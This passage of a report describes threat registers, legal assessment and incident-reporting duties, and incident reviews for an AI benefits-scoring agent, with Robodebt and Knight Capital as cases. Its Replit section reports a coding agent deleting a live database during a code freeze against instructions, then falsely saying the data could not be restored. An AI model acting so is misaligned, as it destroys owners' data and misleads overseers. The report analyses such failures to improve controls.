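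One organisation examined threats while it was still buying a piece of software, and participants credited this with later preventing a ransomware attack. Penetration tests, in which specialists attack the finished system, also tended to draw attention back to problems that teams had left unresolved. The benefits office could use its launch tests the same way, by checking every failure against list entries marked as closed.

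The study probably gives a favourable picture. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre sponsored it and supplied the contacts, most of whom promoted threat modelling at work. No organisation in the study had tried the practice and given it up. The interviews covered security in general, not decisions about people. A benefits office has more departments to coordinate, so follow-up is unlikely to be easier there.

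### Legal duties to make a list

Several governments require something like a threat register before launch. The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Duty | Who makes the list | What it must contain | Is it published? | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | The system's provider | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, with measures to reduce them | No | Starts on 2 December 2027 for benefits systems |
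| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some private firms that use the system | Who might suffer harm, how, and what the organisation will do about it | A summary | Starts on 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | The provider | A plan for collecting data on performance after launch | No | Applies on paper, with little effect yet |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal institutions | Answers to a questionnaire about impact and safeguards | Yes, before launch | In force |
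| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Purpose, data, likely effects, independent review and acceptance of risk | Not the assessment, but agencies list their AI uses each year | Agencies had until April 2026 to comply |
| California's privacy regulations | Larger private businesses | Purpose, personal data, harms, safeguards and the name of the approver | No | Covers new uses since January 2026; further duties start in January 2027 |

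The three North American rules would not cover a city's benefits office, because they apply only to federal bodies or private businesses. A European city's office would come under the EU AI Act. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, cancel or reclaim essential benefits.

### The EU's postponed dates

The Act's rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. A week before that, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and moved the date to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows the same dates.

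If an office launches a system before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only if it later changes the design significantly, or from 2 August 2030 if the system is intended for public authorities. An office that launches in November 2027 could therefore wait until 2030 to do an assessment that an office launching a month later must do before launch. That is a poor reason to hurry, and the EU's data protection law already requires an impact assessment before an organisation uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Scoring every claimant would probably qualify.

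### What the three EU articles require

Article 9 applies to the provider, which is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. If the benefits office built its own scoring model, it would be both the provider and the "deployer", the Act's term for the operator. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. The provider must also set measures and thresholds before testing, as the office did when it chose its pass marks. The remaining risk has to be acceptable for each hazard and for the system overall, but the article does not specify who decides what is acceptable, so that decision falls to whoever signs the register.

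Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by supplying technical information. The conflict between the appeal deadline and the date of the first deduction would be covered, because software could suspend the debt. A shortage of caseworkers might not be, although it could lead to just as many wrongful debts.

The European Commission's *Article 27* covers more of the organisation around the software. It requires the deployer to describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, the groups of people likely to be affected, and the specific harms to them. The deployer must also describe the human oversight and what will happen if the harms occur, including how people can complain. It sends the results to the national authority and updates the information when something changes. Under the European Commission's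 *Annex VIII*, public authorities also put a summary of the findings in an EU database, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces a recital under which this part of the database should be open to the public. A claimant could then learn which harms the office had foreseen, though perhaps not the failure modes behind them.

The July 2026 changes let a deployer refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating the material. That assessment may barely cover wrongful debts, so the office should check that each cross-referenced passage answers the question it is cited for.

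The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life. The EU did not postpone this part of the Act, but the rules that define high-risk systems, and the requirements providers would measure them against, do not start until December 2027. The Commission's guidance on the monitoring plan is due only three months earlier, so an office launching in 2027 will have to choose its own figures.

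The Act will also require the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The office should ask now for a list of known failure modes and for notice of updates, since it will have less bargaining power after it signs the contract for the agent.

### Canada, the United States and California

In Canada, GCcollab's *Text changes to the Directive* assigns responsibility to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or another senior official whom the deputy head chooses. That person must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the final results before the system goes into production. The assessment's questionnaire produces an impact level from I to IV. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV, and institutions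 must publish the peer review findings before launch. *SCITUS* (2026) gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for systems that were already running.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires departments to review the assessment when a system changes. Under Government of Canada guidance, they may also have to update the privacy and security assessments and the legal advice. The benefits office could copy this by listing, beside each reopening event, the other documents that depend on the same facts.

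The White House's budget office issued the US memorandum in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency has to test such a system before launch, and someone who did not help develop the system has to review the agency's assessment. The memorandum also calls for continued monitoring, trained staff and a way to appeal. Agencies can grant themselves waivers, so an outsider needs to look at the waivers as well as the list of systems.

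California's privacy regulator requires a risk assessment before a business starts using automated technology for significant decisions about housing, jobs, lending, education or health care. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess uses that began before 2026. From January 2027 they must also give people notice and, with some exceptions, a chance to opt out. The rules apply when software fully or substantially replaces human judgement. Human review counts as involvement only if the reviewer understands the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A caseworker who approved drafts without opening the payslip would fail this test. The regulations do not cover the benefits office, but the test is a good one for it to adopt.

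### Voluntary standards and the White House accord

The best-known voluntary guide is NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. It divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "manage", an organisation decides whether to go ahead with a system and documents the residual risks. *SCITUS* adapts the framework to Canadian rules, which suggests that one set of records can serve both the framework and those rules.

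ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including how it assesses risks and effects on people and society. Outside auditors can certify an organisation against it. A certificate is evidence that a supplier has a procedure for finding risks, but the office would still have to ask which risks the supplier found. ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, gives guidance on carrying out and documenting impact assessments.

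The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. The accord places no duty on a benefits office, but an office that buys its language model from one of these companies could ask what the auditor examined and against which standard.

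### One register for several duties

The next table is written as if every rule applied to the benefits office. Most of the material is already in the register or its attached documents.

| Part of the register | Duties it would help to meet | What the office would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram and table of decisions | Article 27, Canada, US, California | How long and how often the office will use the system |
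| Threats, failure modes and hazards | Articles 9 and 27, Canada, US, California | The groups of people whom each harm is likely to affect |
| Controls and signed residual risk | Article 9, US, California | A judgement on the overall risk as well as on each entry |
| Test results with pass marks | Article 9, US | The reason for each pass mark |
| Checks by caseworkers | Article 27, Canada, US, California | Evidence that caseworkers can and do reject drafts |
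| Appeals and refunds | Article 27, Canada, US | Instructions that a claimant can follow |
| Monitoring figures and reopening events | Articles 27 and 72, Canada, US, California | A schedule, and the source of each figure |
| Entries where only the city loses money | None of the EU duties | Nothing |

The last row is a reason not to use a legal form as the register. An office that listed only what the EU requires would leave out the supplier's double charges and the debts it failed to collect in time. The forms also have no natural place to record excluded threats and the assumptions behind excluding them, which the office needs when circumstances change.

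### Whether the duties produce only paperwork

Critics of compulsory assessments expect staff to complete the form and change nothing. Participants in the Dutch study largely shared this view, and their organisations rarely made threat modelling compulsory. One participant feared that if it were, teams would "just not write stuff down anymore". Assessments could also change nothing because staff lack the skill to do them. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) found from interviews that many people who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess it systematically.

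The documents that organisations have published, or failed to publish, give the critics some support. New York City requires employers to post bias audits of certain hiring software. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reported that student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer without a posted audit broke the law or considered itself exempt. The risk sections of developers' model cards are mostly empty, which shows that a template alone achieves little.

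Good answers can also count for more than good controls on Canada's questionnaire. Under scoring rules in use by 2023, an institution that earned at least 80 per cent of the points for safeguards got a 15 per cent deduction from its impact score. A system that scored 55 per cent would drop from level III to level II, where the directive does not require a person to make the final decision. The institution answers the questions itself, so a control that exists only in a policy document could help to remove that requirement. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's federal AI register, argues that how well impact assessments work depends on institutions' incentives and on how they carry out the assessments.

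Even careful paperwork can be wrong. Amsterdam's public register entry for Smart Check relied on a test on past applications, and the live pilot contradicted it.

The main reply is that voluntary threat modelling has the same weakness. The Dutch organisations mostly relied on their teams' enthusiasm, but follow-up was patchy and teams seldom revisited their threat models. Participants also struggled to get time and resources from managers. A legal duty with a deadline gives staff grounds to ask for that time, although it doesn't ensure that they use it well.

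Publishing even a thin assessment is also useful, because it tells outsiders that a system exists. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GC HR and Pay* assesses an assistant that answers pay advisers' questions from approved policies. Few people outside the department would otherwise have heard of it. By contrast, the public learned of DWP's early findings of bias only through a freedom-of-information request.

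The critics are right that a filed assessment is weak evidence of a safe system, but they have not shown that organisations would do better without the duty to file one. None of these studies compared similar systems with and without that duty. The details of the duty probably matter a great deal, because a named official, a threshold set before the test and a published result are harder to fake than a completed checklist.

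The benefits office can help avoid empty paperwork by writing its legal filings from the register instead of filling in the forms first. It should also record what each assessment changed, such as a control, a test or a limit on the launch. If an assessment of 60 entries changed nothing, the auditor should pick five entries and ask their owners to show the controls working.

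## Reviewing an incident against the list

Suppose that four months after launch, a welfare adviser phones the benefits office about three clients whose debt notices show twice their true income. The office has to help those three people first, then find out whether its register covered this failure, because a threat nobody thought of needs a different remedy from one that was listed but nobody acted on.

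### From the phone call to a new control

The office first contains the harm by suspending the three debts and any others that might share the fault, even though some will turn out to be correct. It also stops the agent from drafting and has caseworkers write urgent notices by hand. Engineers should not try to repair the software while it is still sending notices, since a hasty repair can make matters worse.

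The second step is to preserve the evidence before anyone changes it. Someone outside the product team copies the payslips, the drafts, the approval logs, the agent's instructions and permissions, and each model's version number. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems of current agents may not keep enough information to trace an incident, so the office should have checked its logs before launch. The same person copies the launch and current versions of the register, in case an owner rewords an entry.

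Reviewers then reconstruct what happened by writing a timeline from the records, noting what each person or program received, what they did with it, and what information was available to them at that moment. They also search for other cases, and here they find 23 wrong notices, 20 of them to people who had not complained. They can ask the agent for an explanation, but its answer is newly generated text and may not match what it did.

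Next, two people who did not build the system separately look for a matching entry in the launch copy. They use the office's rule for comparing lists, under which two entries match if they have the same failure, step and cause. Both choose the entry about the agent counting two months' pay as one. That entry predicted ten such errors a month, with controls stopping eight and leaving two. The table shows two ways the office could have ended up with 23 wrong notices instead of the predicted eight.

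| Over four months (invented figures) | Register's prediction | If the control failed | If the rating was too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by the agent | 40 | 40 | 115 |
| Errors stopped | 32 | 17 | 92 |
| Wrong notices sent | 8 | 23 | 23 |

The harm is the same in the last two columns, but the remedies differ. In the second-to-last column, the agent made as many errors as the team expected, but the controls missed more than half of them. In the last column, the controls stopped 80 per cent of errors, as predicted, but the agent made almost three times as many errors as expected. Reviewers can tell these two cases apart only if the office also keeps the drafts that its controls stopped.

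Finally, the office changes the register and the controls. The auditor repeats the incident in a test copy of the system and closes the entry only if the new control stops the incident. Some legal reporting deadlines expire within days, so somebody should check on the first day whether the office has to tell a regulator.

### Five findings and what each should change

| Finding | How reviewers recognise it | What the office should change |
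|---|---|---|
| Never listed | No entry in the launch copy has the same failure, step and cause | Add the entry, then repeat the kind of search that should have found it |
| Listed but rated too low | The failure happened much more often, or did much more harm, than the entry predicted | Correct the rating, and recheck others that rest on the same assumption |
| Listed, but the control failed | The control was missing, switched off or less effective than its test suggested | Replace and retest the control, and reopen every entry that relies on it |
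| Listed and knowingly accepted | Someone with authority signed for this harm, and the acceptance had not expired | Return the entry to the signer with the actual harm; compensate the people affected |
| Listed, and the warning ignored | Someone reported that the threat was real or growing, and nobody with authority acted | Change who receives warnings and who can stop the system |

The right remedy depends on what went wrong. If a manager ignored a warning, adding entries to the list will not help, because the threat was already on it. If the control failed, raising the entry's severity rating may look responsible while leaving the same weak control in place.

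An acceptance counts only if the signer saw an estimate of the expected harm, and it covers only harm within that estimate. If the head of benefits accepted two wrong notices a month and the office sent six in one month, the acceptance covers only two of them. Without this rule, an office could label any embarrassing incident "accepted" and change nothing.

One incident can have several findings, since several things usually go wrong together. Reviewers should record a finding for each.

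### How hindsight distorts the sorting

Once people know an outcome, it looks easier to predict than it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and it affects each finding differently.

Vague entries look prescient in hindsight. After the payslip errors, an entry such as "the agent may misread documents" seems to have covered them, although it would not have led anyone to check pay periods. The matching rule guards against this by requiring the entry and the incident to have the same cause. The people who wrote the list may also have the opposite bias, preferring to believe that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

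An incident can make a low rating look wrong when it may have been right. Suppose the register has 60 entries, each correctly rated as happening once in 20 years. On average, three will happen each year, and there is a 95 per cent chance of at least one in the first year. A single event is therefore weak evidence against a rating. Similarly, a reasonable decision to accept a risk can look reckless once a claimant has lost a home. Reviewers should ask how likely the observed number of events was if the rating was correct, and whether the people who set the rating had good reasons at the time.

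Hindsight especially distorts how reviewers judge warnings, because an alert that came just before an incident looks unmistakable to someone who has read only that one. If supervisors receive 400 alerts a month and 399 are false alarms (invented figures), missing the real one is normal, and the finding should be that the alert failed as a control. Reviewers should count the similar warnings that led to nothing before blaming anyone for ignoring this one.

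The office can reduce hindsight bias by giving two outsiders the launch register and the timeline up to just before the failure, without telling them what happened next. If they don't see the danger either, the reviewers should hesitate to call it obvious.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid benefits, is the closest large precedent for the benefits office. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), examined it. According to the inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Department of Human Services compared the income employers had reported to the tax office with the income claimants had declared, and asked claimants to explain any difference online. If they did not reply, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, software spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often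 a whole year.

The law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. In an invented example, someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights with no earnings. Averaging the income over the year gives A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the software calculates an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in all, even though the person declared everything correctly and owes nothing.

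Staff had reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, but from September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online process. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. The Senate committee report *Accountability and justice* gives slightly different figures, with A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

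Officials had plenty of evidence before the launch. The table draws on the overview, the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), and The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*.

| Date | What officials knew or wrote | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaged debts might not be consistent with the law | The other department kept developing the scheme |
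| 2014 | An internal analysis found that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from debts that staff had calculated by hand | The department drafted a budget proposal |
| November 2014 | A policy director called the calculation method "flawed" | Work on the proposal continued |
| February 2015 | A brief told two ministers that the law would have to change | One minister approved further development |
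| March 2015 | The proposal to Cabinet left out averaging and stated that the calculation would not change | Cabinet approved it |
| 2015 | In pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact | The department launched without a proper evaluation |

The finding is that officials had identified the threat and their warning was ignored. There was no formal register, but their written advice served the same purpose. "Knowingly accepted" does not fit, because Cabinet's papers did not mention the risk. The finding relies little on hindsight, since officials wrote specific warnings before the launch. The 95 per cent figure counts any difference, however small and in either direction, so it does not mean that 95 per cent of people owed nothing.

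The ignoring sometimes involved deliberate deception. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated six people whom the inquiry had referred to it. Its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found that one official had intentionally misled officers of the other department in 2015, while they were preparing the Cabinet submission, and that a second had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, an official watchdog, in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four.

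The 2017 investigation shows why someone independent should preserve the records. The Department of Social Services first gave the Ombudsman a new legal opinion in favour of averaging, but not the critical advice from 2014. When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, officials provided the 2014 advice along with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The Ombudsman then reported that the system raised accurate debts from the available information, and ministers cited that report for years.

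Warnings after the launch also failed to stop the use of averaging. An appeals tribunal set aside debts because averaging could not prove them. The Department of Human Services followed each ruling for the person concerned but kept using the method on everyone else. A benefits office could easily do the same if its appeals team treats each successful appeal as one corrected mistake. When a method is rejected on appeal, the office should reopen the method's register entry and every debt that relied on it.

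The Royal Commission's recommendations mostly concern how warnings reach decision-makers. They include attaching legal advice to budget proposals, documenting the assumptions behind expected savings, and considering whether to create a body to audit automated decisions. The benefits office can apply the first recommendation by attaching every unresolved objection, in the objector's own words, to the form on which an official accepts a risk.

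### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million after its software sent unintended orders for about 45 minutes. The main record is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying most of its findings and paid a $12 million penalty, according to an SEC press release (2013).

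In 2003, Knight stopped using a feature of its order router called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. The code counted the shares already traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, engineers moved the counter elsewhere in the code and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's on/off setting, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the installation.

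On 1 August 2012, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and activated the old code, which no longer stopped when it should have. The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted stock in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of stock it did not own in 74 others. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute the router ran.

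Engineers looked for the fault while the router was still sending orders. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers working correctly, and the old code started running on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, which is the reason to write the containment step before launch.

The main finding for Knight is "never listed", because neither its 2011 assessment of controls nor the later reviews covered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In the 2011 assessment, staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, which cannot reveal a threat that has no control.

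The firm had listed part of the effect, though. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The positions reached more than 3,000 times that amount, so the limit counts as a failed control. The firm's main risk-monitoring tool also relied on people to watch it, raised no automatic alerts, and did not display the limits.

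From about 8:01 that morning, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", all before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. The fault to record is that nobody had the job of reading them. Adding "warning ignored" to the list would instead blame whoever failed to open an email.

The stronger warning had come ten months earlier, in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used data left over from a weekend test and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm restricted that system's hours, changed one of its controls and added an item to a checklist, but did not check whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. A broader review might not have discovered the old code, but it could have led Knight to install an automatic limit on orders, which would have worked whatever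 the cause. After fixing a fault, the benefits office should therefore look for other ways the same hazard could arise.

### The Replit deletion

Replit's coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025. This incident is harder to classify because the public evidence comes mostly from posts by two people. Jason Lemkin, founder of the company SaaStr, was building software with the agent and had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing should change. The agent then ran destructive commands without permission, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, which dates the incident to 18 July.

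The newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs, a weak source for such precise figures, reports that the database held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, and that the agent also invented about 4,000 user accounts. It also reports that Lemkin gave eleven instructions not to touch the live system.

The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, did work. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, but the accounts agree that Lemkin got the data back. Anyone who had believed the agent might have given up or overwritten the backup, so reviewers should check an agent's account against other records.

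Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and wrote that it should "never be possible". Within days, the company had begun separating customers' development databases from their live ones. Fortune reports that the company also improved the rollback function and worked on a mode that lets the agent plan without changing anything.

For Replit, the finding has to be "unknown". Perhaps nobody at the company had listed the threat, or somebody had rated it too low, or managers had accepted it until engineers could separate the databases. Separating test data from live data is an old practice in software, but concluding from this that the company must have known is hindsight unless a document from before the launch supports it. The case is a good argument for keeping a dated register, which would let a company determine which of these happened.

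The finding is clearer on Lemkin's side, where a control failed. He had foreseen unwanted changes and used a freeze to prevent them, but the freeze was only an instruction, which the agent could disobey. The remedy is to remove the agent's permission to change live data.

### Reporting duties in three laws

An operator may also have to report an incident to a regulator, but the legal definitions of "incident" are much narrower than the everyday meaning. The definitions and most of the deadlines in the table come from Sidhu and colleagues.

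| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of the most advanced AI models | Developers of the most advanced AI models |
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury after someone steals or alters a model's weights, or after loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this clearly raises catastrophic risk | The same as in California |
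| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, as the governor announced on signing the Act |
| Do near misses count? | No | Only the deception | Only the deception |
| Position in December 2026 | Little effect before December 2027 | In force | Starts in 2027 |

Article 73, like the EU's duty to monitor a system after launch, will matter little until the high-risk rules start. A European benefits office that built its own scoring model will then have to decide which incidents count as serious. An eviction that damages someone's health might count, and so might unlawful discrimination in flagging. A wrong notice that the office cancels the next day probably would not. The office should settle such examples with its lawyers beforehand, because 15 days leaves little time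 to agree on definitions.

The two state laws would apply, if at all, to the supplier of the agent's language model. The office cannot rely on them for news of the supplier's problems. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that neither law requires public disclosure and that the EU has no duty to combine or publish the reports it receives. They found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reporting as of May 2026. The office's contract should therefore require the supplier to report problems to the office.

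These laws probably would not have required a report in any of the three cases. Robodebt's averaging and Knight's router followed fixed rules that people had written, so they might not count as AI. The Replit agent was a general coding tool, and nobody died in that incident.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a wrong draft that a caseworker sends back. The office should record near misses even where the law does not cover them, because they are far more common than known harms. At the rates predicted in the register for the payslip error, the office would have 96 near misses and 24 wrong notices a year. If only one wrong notice in five leads to a successful appeal, the office will learn of about five of them. A change in the agent's behaviour will therefore show up much sooner in the near misses than in the successful appeals.

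Aviation and other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. The benefits office can build a simple one in which software logs each draft it blocks, and a caseworker who rejects a draft picks a reason from a short list. Managers should not use these records to rate individual caseworkers, or people will stop filling them in.

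Near misses come only from failures that some control can catch. A misfiled wage report that looks normal to everyone produces wrong debts but no near misses. A rise in the number of near misses can also mean that staff have become more alert, not that the agent has become worse.

Some incidents come to light only because a person reports them, as the welfare adviser did in the opening example. In generative AI cloud services, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of detected incidents. This figure cannot show how many incidents both people and monitors missed.

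### Learning from other organisations' incidents

The office can use public databases to learn from failures elsewhere. The best known, the AI Incident Database, consists mostly of news reports that people submit through a web form and editors review. Its March 2025 version contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with between one and 58 reports per incident (Richards, Benn and Zilka, *From Incidents to Insights*, 2025). The OECD monitors news media to compile another database.

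The AI Incident Database and the OECD define "incident" differently. The database includes near harm, such as self-driving Uber cars that ran red lights, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). The OECD reserves "incident" for actual harm and calls potential harm a "hazard", a word safety engineers use differently.

News reports seldom explain why a system failed. The database's editors have invited companies to add their own accounts since 2023, but Richards and colleagues report that only 5.8 per cent of new incidents have received a response. Official investigations are much more useful. One researcher identified 24 sources of risk behind a fatal self-driving car crash, largely because transport regulators had published detailed findings. The order on Knight Capital also explains the cause in detail, down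 to the missed server.

The databases also favour sudden events over slow ones, and Mengesha and colleagues add that they favour events reported in English. Slow harms are hard to record even when editors know about them. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the algorithm began to cause harm, or when the harm ended for families whose children went into foster care. Editors must also choose whether to record one scandal or thousands of separate injuries.

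That choice can make counts almost meaningless. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 2024 entries described two cases of harm, but the 2025 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because a few of them summarised whole groups of users.

Counts also depend on how many people use a system and how readily anyone reports a problem, as well as on how dangerous the system is. Mengesha and colleagues therefore recommend a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period. The benefits office might ask, "Of the claimants who receive a debt notice each month, how many owe nothing?" If wrong notices rise from 100 to 150 while all notices rise from 2,000 to 4,000 (invented figures), more people suffer harm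 but the rate falls from 5 to 3.75 per cent, so the office needs both the count and the rate.

Other organisations' incidents are most useful as prompts for reviewing the office's own system. Once a month, the keeper of the register could pick a few that involve similar decisions, tools or harms, and ask where on the office's own diagram each could happen. The table shows this exercise for the three cases.

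| Incident elsewhere | Where it could happen in the benefits office | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Knight left old code on one server | An old version of the scoring model, kept as a backup, starts scoring claims | Software checks every morning that each server runs the approved version |
| Knight's limit could not stop orders | Supervisors see that notices have doubled, but the system keeps sending them | Software holds all notices above 150 a day until the head of benefits approves them (invented figure) |
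| Robodebt treated silence as agreement | A claimant who has moved never sees the notice, and deductions begin | No deduction begins until the office has confirmed contact |
| Replit's agent could change live data during development | Engineers test the agent with an account that also works on the real claims database | The test copy has its own accounts and no connection to real claims |

If an incident could not happen in the office, the keeper should record the reason with the register's other assumptions. For the Replit case, the reason might be that the office's agent cannot change live data. The keeper would then reopen the case if someone asked to give the agent that permission.
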